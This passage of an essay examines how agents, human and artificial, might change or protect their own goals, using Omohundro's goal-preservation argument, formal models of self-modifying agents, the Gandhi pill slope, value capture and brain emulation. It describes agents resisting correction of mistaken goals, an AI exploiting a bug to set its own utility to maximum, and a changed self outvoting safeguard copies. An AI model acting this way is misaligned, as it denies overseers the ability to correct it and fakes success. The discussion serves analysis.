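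The doctors put the choice to him while the stimulator was off, and he chose the hospital. His goals had first changed as an accident of treatment, but this time he knew from experience what he would become. He could accept what he would want when manic, without approving of it, in order to be able to move. The hospital also limited the damage he could do while manic. The woman with the thalamic electrode had asked for that kind of protection, but she could get the stimulator back by demanding it, whereas he would be living among people whose job was to refuse his demands.

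## Formal arguments about agents that can change their own goals

The patient who chose the psychiatric hospital decided while his stimulator was off, so he judged his future manic self by the goals he had then. An agent considering a change to its goals can judge the change only by its present goals. According to a well-known argument about artificial minds, a capable agent will therefore usually refuse the change.

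### Why an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless somebody deliberately counteracted them. One is a tendency to protect their own goals. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its present goals best.
2. Changing its own goals is one of the actions open to it.
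3. After a change, its future self will act on the new goals.
4. A future self with new goals will usually do less for the present ones than a future self that still has them.
5. The agent will therefore usually expect a change of goals to turn out badly by its present goals, and will refuse it.

The agent protects its goals for the same reason it would protect a useful tool, so it doesn't need to be fond of its goals or afraid of change.

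The LessWrong page *preference stability* illustrates this with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he expects that he would then kill people, which he regards as bad. It makes no difference to him that he might be delighted with the pill after taking it. The example works only if Gandhi knows what the pill does.

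*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the same argument, describes an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist. If the arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning books, it will work against everything it used to want.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own goals, such as spending as much time as possible with a utility function that assigns zero to everything. It might also save memory by deleting part of its utility function that it never expects to use. He considers both of these unlikely. In the third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent might gain by becoming vengeful, as long as others can see that it has.

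An agent can sometimes serve its current goals by changing them. Suppose a gang demands $20,000 a year from a shopkeeper who cares only about money. Fighting back would cost him $50,000 a year, so he pays, and the gang knows he will. If he could turn himself into someone who would gladly spend $50,000 on revenge, the gang would leave him alone, and he would be $20,000 a year better off by his original standards. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that are likely to cover most such cases. The agent must expect to do better by its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The change may also be hard to reverse. In a story from the paper, an AI that has adopted kinder goals searches its own memory for any hidden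 mechanism its former self might have planted to change it back.

Agents may also give up goals under pressure. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a page on Omohundro's website, a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one might prefer altered goals to destruction. Omohundro presents these situations as rare, but they are more common for people, who live among others who can pay them, threaten them and read their faces.

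Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject the argument's conclusion in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to pursue any goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. This seems wrong about the pill, because Gandhi still opposes killing when he takes it and can foresee that taking it is a bad way to get what he wants. The objection is stronger when a goal fades without any decision, as the student's goal of becoming a doctor probably did. Omohundro's argument would have given her a reason to avoid whatever she expected to weaken her interest in medicine, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that the interest would last.

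### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and looked for the conditions under which it holds. In their model, time passes in steps. At step t the agent takes an action, a_t, and the world responds with an observation, e_t. A utility function, u, scores what has happened so far between 0 and 1 at each step. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies each by a discount factor, γ, once for every step it has to wait:

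total value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a perfect score at every step gives a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ) = 10. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.

To let the agent modify itself, Everitt and colleagues give each action a second part, which chooses the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. An agent leaves itself alone by choosing the one it already has. They then compare three agents:

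- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on choosing by its present policy.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it takes into account that its modified self will be doing the choosing.

For example, a woman plays one game of chess a day, cares only about her results, and averages 0.8 a game. Her discount factor is 0.9. She can take a pill that would make her value every result at 1. She would then play carelessly and average 0.1 by her old standard.

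| Agent | Value of refusing the pill | Value of taking it | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Refuses |

The hedonistic player gets 10 because she counts her future delight as success. The ignorant player gets 8 both times because she assumes she will keep playing as she does now. The realistic player expects one more good game, worth 0.8, and then a lifetime of poor ones worth 0.9 in all. In Everitt and colleagues' version, an AI told to win at chess finds a bug in the program it uses to enter moves. The bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1 forever.

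They prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, no plan is better than switching at once to a utility function that gives everything the top score. For the ignorant agent, two plans that differ only in a single self-modification have the same value, so its best plan may include any self-modification. For the realistic agent, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose just as well, by the original utility function, as the first would have.

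The proof of the third theorem works one step at a time. If a new policy would choose badly after some observation, adopting it lowers the value the agent expects, because the agent gives every observation some chance of happening. An agent that always takes the best action therefore won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 that at least one of the best plans involves no modification, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers all the best plans of a realistic agent.

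They call the good performance of realistic agents nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the original utility function, which is exactly what a realistic agent maximizes. The theorem's assumptions are more useful than this result. The agent must always find the best action and know what each modification would do to it. Its utility function must neither reward nor punish modification as such, and the modification must not itself affect what happens next in the world.

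Realistic agents have faults too. They will resist correction if their designers made a mistake in the original goal. They may also modify themselves so that they no longer explore, because trying unfamiliar things usually involves some loss by their current standards.

### Changing oneself by accident

An ignorant agent changes its goals by accident, because its model of the world doesn't include itself and so doesn't account for its actions' effects on itself. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. This is self-modification by their definition, because the rover will behave differently from then on.

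In the theorem, the ignorant agent is indifferent and would harm itself only if it happened to break a tie the wrong way. Outside the theorem, a harmful change may come with a small benefit, which breaks the tie in its favour. Suppose the chess player's pill also sharpens her concentration today, adding 0.05 to her score. The ignorant player now expects 8.05 with the pill and 8 without it, so she takes it every time, although its true value to her is 1.75. This is accidental self-modification in the strict sense, and being better at chess would not protect her from it.

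Everitt and colleagues say it is an open problem what happens when an agent has to learn what its modifications do. *Preference stability* describes a similar difficulty. A less advanced agent may want to improve itself without changing its goals, but not know which improvements would preserve them.

People resemble all three agents at different times. Someone who refuses to try heroin because she might come to want nothing else reasons like the realistic agent. A man who can't afford a house and tries to stop wanting one is a little like the hedonistic agent, although he is unlikely to keep changing his desires until everything pleases him.

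For slower changes, the ignorant agent is probably the closest match. The surveys by Quoidbach and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much they will change, and the patients who began gambling after taking Parkinson's drugs had taken them to move more easily. A student who joins a band for one enjoyable evening a week rarely considers how fifty such evenings will affect her interest in chemistry. The same person can be realistic about heroin and ignorant about rehearsals, perhaps simply because heroin's effects are well known.

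### Agents that choose imperfectly

Even someone who foresees the effects of every change may not always choose the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by some small amount, ε. If it can't modify itself, its losses stay small. If it can, the most it might be losing after t steps, compared with an agent that had not modified itself, is

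ε ÷ γ^(t−1)

up to the maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, 0.21 at the thirtieth and 1.7 at the fiftieth. By the sixty-seventh it has reached 10, which is everything the agent could have gained.

The loss can grow like this because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a loss of 1.7 at the fiftieth step counts as only about 0.01, which is no bigger than the errors the agent already makes. The agent may therefore accept a modification that will badly damage its later performance. The more heavily it discounts the future, the faster the loss can grow. With γ = 0.99, the same agent's loss would take more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

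Tětek and colleagues found that three other faults do not compound in this way. An agent with slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor loses something, but no more than if it couldn't modify itself. It still refuses any change that looks bad to it. This is less reassuring for people, because the agent in the model can choose exactly the modification it wants. All these results describe worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

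*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that modifications which improve an agent's present performance can also make it worse at learning from later feedback. For example, a writer who stops reading criticism because it upsets her may write more at first but be harder to correct later.

### Gandhi and the weaker pill

Gandhi has an obvious reason to refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Scott Alexander asks what happens if each pill makes Gandhi only 1 percent less reluctant to kill and comes with $1 million. With 99 percent of his old reluctance, Gandhi would still be extremely peaceful, and he could save lives by donating the money, so he accepts. The person offering the pills then repeats the offer.

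If each pill leaves 99 percent of the weight that Gandhi gave to nonviolence before taking it, n pills leave 0.99ⁿ of the original weight:

| Pills | Weight left on nonviolence | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $1 million |
| 5 | 95% | $5 million |
| 10 | 90% | $10 million |
| 69 | 50% | $69 million |
| 100 | 37% | $100 million |
| 300 | 5% | $300 million |

Alexander supposes that every Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 percent more murderous, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares slightly less about nonviolence, and is comfortable taking five more. This repeats until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi, even though the original Gandhi would have refused a single pill that did this and no later Gandhi chose to become much worse than he was.

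This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. A realistic Gandhi would foresee that he would decide about the sixth pill with values changed by the first five, and would refuse the first one unless he had some way to stop. When Gandhi plans to take five pills and then stop, he makes the ignorant agent's mistake of assuming that he will still follow his present policy. He knows what each pill does and is wrong only about what he will choose after taking it.

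The arithmetic depends on every step going the same way. If each of 100 changes were equally likely to raise or lower the weight by 1 percent, Gandhi would typically end up only about 10 percent from where he began. The German activists' values look more like this second case, since they mostly went up and down around a usual level. A person is at greater risk of drifting far when something keeps pushing in one direction, as a salary or a circle of friends might.

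The steps also have to stay large enough. One of Alexander's readers, who has trouble stopping an activity once he starts, sets a timer for 20 minutes. If he still wants to continue when it rings, he sets it for 10 minutes, then 5, and so on, so he wastes at most 40 minutes. If each of Gandhi's pills had half the effect of the one before, he would keep about 98 percent of his pacifism no matter how many he took.

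### A limit chosen in advance

Refusing even the first pill seems a waste of a million dollars. Alexander proposes that the original Gandhi set a limit of five pills and give his later self a reason to keep to it. He could swear a solemn oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

This works only if Gandhi would lose more by breaking the limit than he expects to gain. If, after five pills, he values five more at $5 million, the threat of losing possessions worth $3 million to him won't stop him. The pills also shouldn't change how much he minds the penalty. If he had promised to fund a war if he took too many, that prospect would frighten him less with every pill, but he would presumably stay just as attached to his possessions.

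Gandhi must set his limit on the number of pills before he takes the first one, because after taking five he would still want a limit but would set it at ten.

Setting a limit in advance helps partly because it changes the options being compared. Alexander describes playing the computer game *Civilization* on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more to him than ten minutes of sleep. The same is true at 12:10 and 12:20, so he may still be playing at sunrise. If he has decided beforehand to stop at midnight, he can treat the choice as one between stopping now and probably playing all night, and he goes to bed.

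Midnight works better as a limit than 12:10 because it stands out. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who can't communicate often settle on the same obvious option. Gandhi's earlier and later selves can't negotiate either. A later Gandhi could argue that six pills is as sensible a limit as five, but he would find it harder to argue that one pill is the same as none. That may be why many people who have had trouble with alcohol find it easier to drink nothing than to keep to two glasses.

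### How unstable agents might become stable

In these examples an agent starts with one goal and tries to keep it. Rob Bensinger instead tells a story about Alice, whose goals change when she becomes a werewolf at every full moon. He argues that an agent does not need a stable goal to work toward stability. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice each see that a single permanent goal would achieve more than switching back and forth, although they disagree about which goal it should be.

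Some invented scores show when they would merge and when one would get rid of the other:

| Outcome | Human-Alice's score | Werewolf-Alice's score |
|---|---|---|
| They keep undoing each other's work | 60 | 20 |
| They merge and pursue a compromise | 80 | 50 |
| Human-Alice cures herself | 100 | 0 |

Human-Alice and the werewolf both do better by merging than by fighting. But human-Alice does best with a cure, and she is in charge for about 28 nights out of 29. She has a reason to compromise only if the werewolf can stop the cure or do a lot of damage first. Mergers therefore seem likely between selves of similar strength, while a much stronger self will get rid of the other.

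Alice and Werewolf-Alice can bargain only because each keeps coming back. Werewolf-Alice can punish a broken promise at the next full moon. The student's eighteen-year-old self could have bound her later self with a contract, but the two could not have made a deal, because the later self didn't exist yet and the earlier one would not be around to keep her side of it. Alice is a better model for someone whose wishes alternate, such as a man who diets on weekdays and gives up every Saturday.

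In his lecture, Omohundro also argues that competition tends to make agents more coherent by removing inconsistent preferences, which rivals can exploit, as the trader with the blue and red points could. An agent that could examine its own workings might also remove inconsistencies that nobody had exploited yet.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post on Omohundro's predictions, uses people as possible counterexamples. People aren't expected utility maximizers, and many don't try to become more rational. The Puritan John Cotton warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to serve Satan. A commenter on the post objected to another of its examples, people who sacrifice some mental ability for pleasure, arguing that they are only trading a means for an end, as people do when they spend money on a holiday.

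The post has better arguments than these. People do fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money to the same trick repeatedly, so they are under little pressure to remove every inconsistency. Becoming a maximizer is also risky. A maximizer will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes, so someone who left friendship out when she wrote down her goals might lose it for good. She has more reason to stay as she is if she understands herself poorly. Human-Alice should therefore check the compromise very carefully before she merges.

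An agent can also manage without merging its values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contrasts an optimizer that has one overriding goal with a conglomerate of values, which has to compromise and sometimes choose at random. The conglomerate has an advantage in planning because its many values rule out most courses of action from the start, while an agent with one distant goal would have to consider an astronomical number of possible steps. If nostalgebraist is right that people became so capable without a fixed outermost goal, they have less to gain from acquiring one.

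### Agents that welcome revision

An agent may also invite changes to its goals because it isn't sure they are the right ones. For example, a donor might want to give $10,000 to whichever cause matters most. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she should help people and a 40 percent chance that she should help animals. Giving to the right cause is worth 10 and giving to the wrong one is worth 0, so giving to people today has an expected value of 6.

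If a year of reading and argument would settle the question, and the delay subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, then waiting is worth 9. She should wait, even though she may end up as an animal campaigner. But she should refuse a pill that would convince her that animals matter most whether or not they do, because by her current estimate taking it is worth only 4. Both the reading and the pill could make her a campaigner, but she welcomes the reading because she expects it to do so only if animals really do matter most.

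This fits Omohundro's argument, because her deeper goal of giving to the most important cause stays the same throughout. But this depends on how the agent represents its uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning replaces an agent's utility function, instead of informing a fixed one, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a different remedy for AI systems and proves that, under certain conditions, a designer can rebuild a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it and otherwise acts as it would have before. The proof covers only goals that don't include their own preservation, and people can't rebuild their goals so precisely.

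People also find it hard to tell whether their goals were changed by good arguments or by something else, as a pill might change them. A year among animal campaigners would expose the donor to good arguments, but also to friendship and approval, which might move her whether or not the arguments were sound. She could ask whether she would have reached the same view if she had read the same books in a different order or in different company. nostalgebraist could not fully explain why his younger self had been wrong about ethics, so he may have been unable to tell which kind of change he had undergone.

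### Choosing on behalf of changing selves

Some changes of goal don't correct any mistake. The woman in an earlier section gave 8 to a life without children and 5 to being a parent, but if she became a parent, she would give them 3 and 9. If she followed Omohundro's argument, she would use only her present numbers and stay childless. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that she decide on behalf of all her selves, using a weighted average of the value that each would give to the life she ends up living.

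If she remains childless and her values stay the same, her present and later selves both give that life 8, so it averages 8. If she becomes a parent, her present self gives that life 5 and her later self gives it 9. With equal weights this averages 7, so she should stay childless. Parenthood averages higher only if she gives her later self more than three quarters of the weight. Pettigrew doesn't think everyone has to use the same weights, and he allows past selves to count too. On his view, the student at thirty could give some weight to what she wanted at eighteen.

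The method requires her selves to use a common scale. But parents may just use higher numbers, so that the 9 she would give later means no more than the 7 she would give now. Pettigrew accepts that his proposal depends on such comparisons and tries to show how a person could make them.

The same method raises a harder problem for the chess player. Refusing the pill is worth 8 to both her present and later selves. Taking it is worth 1.7 to her present self and 10 to the contented self she would become, so she should take it if that later self gets more than about 76 percent of the weight, almost the same threshold as for parenthood. Yet most people would respect a woman who had a child because she trusted the parent she would become, and would worry about one who took a pill that made losing feel like winning. To justify treating the two cases differently, we need a reason beyond these averages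 to trust the parent's judgement more than the contented chess player's.

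## Could a person become a runaway optimizer by accident?

Peter Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, considers agents that change themselves without knowing what will happen, unlike the chess player who knowingly takes a pill that makes losing feel like winning. He expects precise tools for altering a mind to arrive long before anyone knows how to use them, because manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding it. People can already change themselves deeply with drugs and surgery, but only crudely.

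Suber writes mostly about machines that can edit their own code, since they would have precise tools first, but he thinks people will face the same questions once their tools are precise enough. A machine that could rewrite itself might soon work out how to enlarge its memory, but to tell funnier jokes it would have to experiment, which Suber considers about as dangerous as trial and error in brain surgery.

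A failed experiment might change what the agent wants. One of Suber's machines tries to cure its migraines but ends up unable to stop bringing them on, though it still finds them unbearable. Another tries to become less narcissistic and ends up pursuing its own interests through violence. One such change could also lead to another. The machine edits itself to get A, and a side effect makes it want B. It then edits itself to get B, and comes to want C. Suber calls this desire surfing. He sees no reason why it would have to stop, or why the original machine would find the later desires acceptable.

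Unlike Gandhi with his pills, a desire surfer doesn't know what the next change will do. If each edit had a 2 percent chance of altering her goals in a way she didn't intend, the chance of at least one such change in fifty edits would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. After the first one, she would choose the remaining edits according to her altered goals.

Suber doesn't think this always ends badly. Many adults are glad to have become people their younger selves would have deplored. If an agent agrees to each step and harms nobody else, he sees no justification for stopping it. He allows in a note that the agent's consent might not count if it acquired a new desire only by modifying itself clumsily while pursuing the old one. That exception could cover most accidental changes of goal.

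Precise tools would also help people only as far as they wanted help. A drinker who wants to quit more than she wants to drink could use such a tool to remove her craving. If her craving were stronger than her wish to quit, Suber argues, she would have no reason to remove it, and might use the tool to remove her guilt instead.

### Ways to turn back

One reader of Suber's essay worried about "accidentally becoming an X-maximizer", where X is something the reader would not now want to maximize, and proposed these precautions:

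- Make only changes that you can completely undo.
- Arrange for something outside your control to undo each new change after a short, fixed time.
- Afterwards, review your memories and any records of the changed period.
- Never make a change permanent without a plan for reversing it.
- Keep copies of your earlier selves, if copying is possible, and let them veto new changes.

People can already roughly follow most of this advice. For example, a patient can try a drug for a month, have her doctor stop it, and ask her family what she was like while taking it.

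But a short trial can miss effects that develop slowly. Parkinson's patients developed compulsions over several years of treatment, so a month on a dopamine agonist would probably have seemed safe to most of them. Reversing the change may not remove its effects either, since the compulsions often continued after patients stopped taking the drugs. Suber adds that any harm the agent does to others during a trial may outlast the trial. He suggests experimenting only when the agent can't hurt anyone, as Odysseus did by having his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens.

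The changed person may also refuse to be changed back. If she is competent and happy, Suber thinks that forcing her would be like "deprogramming" a Methodist who had converted to Islam, on the grounds that the Methodist would never have agreed to convert. She could authorize the reversal beforehand in a kind of living will, but she would have to define a botched change before she knew what might go wrong. It would be fairly easy to check whether she had become violent, but much harder to check whether she cared less about her friends, particularly if the main evidence is her own account.

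The reader who proposed the vetoes saw that a self with a bad new goal could get around them. It could propose many harmless changes, each producing another copy with a vote, until the earlier copies could no longer block anything, and then erase them. Suppose that five copies date from before the bad change and that a veto requires a third of the votes. Once there are eleven newer copies, the original five have only 5 of the 16 votes, or 31 percent, and can no longer veto a change.

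Giving the oldest copies a permanent veto would prevent this, but those copies might also block improvements. The reader had already outgrown several sets of goals, starting with food and physical comfort and later adding friendship, play and study. A copy made at age four might have vetoed school. The reader also thought it seemed unethical to drag a twentieth-century human into the distant future just to act as a safeguard.

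### What a runaway would require

An accidental change of goal is not enough to make someone a runaway optimizer. The four conditions below are not an established test, but simply divide the definition into parts that we can check separately:

1. **The goal narrows.** One aim displaces most of what the person used to care about.
2. **Competence survives.** The person can still plan and recover from setbacks.
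3. **The new goal resists reversal.** The person, or something in their surroundings, keeps the goal in place when others try to change it back.
4. **Means grow.** Pursuing the goal brings the person more money, influence or other resources with which to pursue it.

Three ways of changing a person's goals meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Route | Goal narrows | Competence survives | New goal resists reversal | Means grow |
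|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and brain stimulation | Yes, in the worst cases | Partly | Partly | Not in the reported cases |
| Adopting a simple score, such as a daily step count | Yes, in one part of life | Yes | Partly | Only if the score brings money, rank or influence |
| Editing a computer copy of one's own brain | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Probably |

The woman with the thalamic electrode clearly met the first condition, but she sometimes begged for help and gained nothing that would have secured her supply of current. The Parkinson's patients who began to gamble kept more of their abilities, but gambling usually leaves people with less money. A drug that strengthened an appetite for work might be more dangerous, because someone who suddenly cared only about expanding her company could become richer every year, and her doctor might take a long time to recognize this as a side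 effect. The clinical reports described earlier contain no such case.

Many accidents would probably also destroy the abilities that a runaway optimizer needs. Besides new desires, Suber's list of possible injuries includes losing the ability to weigh risks, set priorities and wait for a reward. A clumsy change to a complicated mind seems more likely to damage its planning than to leave it intact and direct it toward a new goal.

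### When a score replaces a value

A step counter can change its owner's priorities without changing their abilities. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes two friends, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits on a long European holiday with one of his relatives. John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps were more important than art or friendship.

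Nguyen calls this value capture. A person begins with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Something around them, often an institution, offers an explicit and usually simpler version. That version then dominates their decisions in one part of life, though they haven't adapted it to themselves. In a recent interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen said that "the simplified version takes over."

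Using a score doesn't always lead to capture. Someone who wants to feel less clumsy and broken after too much time at a laptop might aim for more steps because they are easy to count. If she asks herself after a few months whether she feels any better, and is willing to drop the target if she doesn't, she is still guided by what she originally valued.

The capture can be hard to notice because people may keep describing their values the same way. Nguyen gives the example of an academic who says throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but comes to judge her articles by how often others cite them. She then writes more articles like the ones that were cited often. If she rated the importance of truth in a survey every ten years, her ratings would stay the same.

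Some people want to be captured, because they hope a Fitbit will make them exercise. But Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing one for health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that larger aim. They had changed their own goals by accident, using a device anyone can buy. This evidence is anecdotal, and Nguyen doesn't say how often it happens, but he also draws on more systematic research.

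In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or helping the local community, and choosing between them often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. They found from online discussions that the rankings came to dominate most applicants' choices. Some applicants had a practical reason to follow the rankings, since employers also look at them, but a majority seemed to care about the rankings themselves.

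It is hard to tell a new goal from a sensible response to incentives here. A law school that kept to its old mission and fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants, so its administrators may have chased rank without valuing it. The United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life is a better test. Nguyen reports that the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments became very invested in their position, even though it brought no concrete rewards and the committee that published the ranking had warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification.

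The law schools also show how a higher score can bring more resources. A school that rises in the rankings attracts more money and stronger applicants, which help it rise further. Money, unlike a step count, can also be used to get more of itself. One of Nguyen's examples is a person who enters a career for joy and ends up caring only about the pay. If she invested her earnings at a return of 7 percent a year, they would double in about ten years and quadruple in about twenty, even if she saved nothing more.

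Unhappiness often leads people to change their goals. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people try out specific goals, notice whether living by them leaves them interested or bored, and adjust. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, as most new climbers do, and was miserable. He began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from his trips happy. People are less tempted to adjust a goal when it is a score, because much of a score's appeal is that everyone uses the same one, but they can still get bored pursuing it.

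### Editing an emulated brain

A brain emulation, or upload, would be a computer program that copied a particular person's brain closely enough to think as they do. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, cited in Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), suggested that emulations might be feasible by the middle of the century. Saad (2025) calls progress toward detailed human brain emulations modest and says they may be decades away.

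Uploads could get around their lack of self-knowledge by trial and error. Sotala describes how an upload might make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one differently, and test them over a long period. It could then delete the copies whose changes were harmful or useless. He acknowledges that some changes could cause unforeseen problems.

Testing would catch many accidents, but it could also select for one. Suppose an uploaded woman tests 1,000 edits, each on a copy of herself, to find which makes her work fastest. Only ten of the edits make her indifferent to her friends, but the copies with those edits take no evenings off, so one of them will probably win. She may then adopt the winning edit with more confidence than if she hadn't tested it. She could also test for friendship, but she would have to think of everything she wanted to keep and find a way to measure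 it. Her tests could then have the same problem as the Fitbit.

Sotala also suggests that uploads could edit out boredom and fatigue, since a mind that never tired of its work would have a clear advantage. But boredom helps people notice that a goal doesn't suit them. If Nguyen had been unable to feel bored or miserable, he might still be working his way up the difficulty scale.

An edited mind might also resist repair. Sotala's example is an upload that is upset about its friends' deaths and gives itself the delusion that they will always be alive. Once it believes this, it may no longer want to correct the mistake.

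Uploads differ most from ordinary people in how quickly their capabilities could grow. A mind that ran 10 percent faster than its rivals would have more than a month of extra thinking time each year. It could also copy itself onto any hardware it could buy, rent or steal. Sotala estimated that a mind could make about 12,000 copies of itself if it hacked no more computers than the best malware of 2012 and personal computers became a hundred times more powerful. This estimate depends on his guess about how much computing power a mind requires, and he allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now. If the original woman wanted wealth for herself and each copy wanted it for itself, the 12,000 copies might spend much of their time competing.

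Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how a person might change a little at a time. Someone having a bad day edits their brain to feel slightly better from then on. Permanent bliss now seems less unappealing, so they edit it again, and so on until they do almost nothing except feel satisfied. This person would have a narrow goal that they didn't want to change, but they would threaten nobody else because they wouldn't be gathering resources.

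The essay's other, more worrying comparison is to a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest took over, and after 74 generations a molecule of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220, because it had lost everything it didn't need for copying. Sotala fears that minds that can copy and edit themselves would also lose whatever doesn't help them compete. Most uploads might keep their love of music and conversation, but the few that removed it could do more work and buy more hardware. Runaway optimizers could then end up owning most of the computers even if nobody became one by accident. This depends on competition being fierce enough that a taste for music is a serious handicap, which hasn't been true of people so far.

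Accidents could also happen while engineers were building the emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a true copy of a human would mostly share human values, despite being very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. But researchers may not be able to measure everything that matters in a brain. The essay quotes the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which predicts that detailed recordings of how individual cells behave across a human brain will remain permanently out of reach. If engineers used machine learning to fill the gaps, they might get a mind that behaved like the original for thirty seconds, then slowly diverged from it as it learned in ways that no human does. They could check that it was useful more easily than that it was still human, so they might preserve its competence better than its values.

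Other people could also endanger an upload. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that opening up the technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. An intruder could change the goals of an upload on an insecure computer.

### Human paperclippers

A person could also gain enormous power while keeping ordinary values. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether humans might then be "paperclippers" to one another. The word comes from a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them.

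The worry is that two goals can favor the same actions in everyday life but conflict at extremes. Suppose the benefit someone gets from walking s thousand steps a day is 10s − s²/4. The benefit is about 44 at 5,000 steps and 75 at 10,000, so in this range the step count is a good guide to the benefit. The benefit reaches its maximum of 100 at 20,000 steps and falls back to zero at 40,000. Only someone with the time and stamina to walk more than 20,000 steps would discover that further steps reduce the benefit.

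Carlsmith describes a general version of this argument, known as extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may closely match the right one among familiar options. But a very powerful optimizer searches far beyond these, where the two may no longer match, so an option's top score under the wrong function may not indicate how good it is under the right one.

People's moral views seem to agree in ordinary cases but diverge when taken to extremes. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's observation that utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religion might recommend spending all our time singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even utilitarians can want opposite things, since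 those who count both happiness and suffering would fill the universe with bliss, while those who count only suffering might prefer it empty.

Yudkowsky argues that losing a single human value could be enough to make the future worthless. One of his examples is a mind without boredom, which might replay one perfect experience forever. An upload that edited out boredom to get more work done would be such a mind. But Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would already be paperclippers. Carlsmith also credits Katja Grace with pointing out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different, so they don't show that every small difference would be disastrous.

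People might come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, the argument implies, absurdly, that each person should trust only themselves with great power, because nobody's values exactly match anyone else's. It also implies that they shouldn't trust themselves tomorrow, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

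Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would do much better than a paperclipper, both at not killing everyone and at making the future pleasant to live in. He also thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that any one agent gets total control. People have never shared a single utility function, and they live together partly because laws, rivals and limited resources prevent any of them from imposing their own. On this view, gaining power is more dangerous than having unusual goals. Someone who cares only about stamps is harmless on an ordinary salary, but absolute power could make someone with ordinary opinions about how others should live extremely dangerous.

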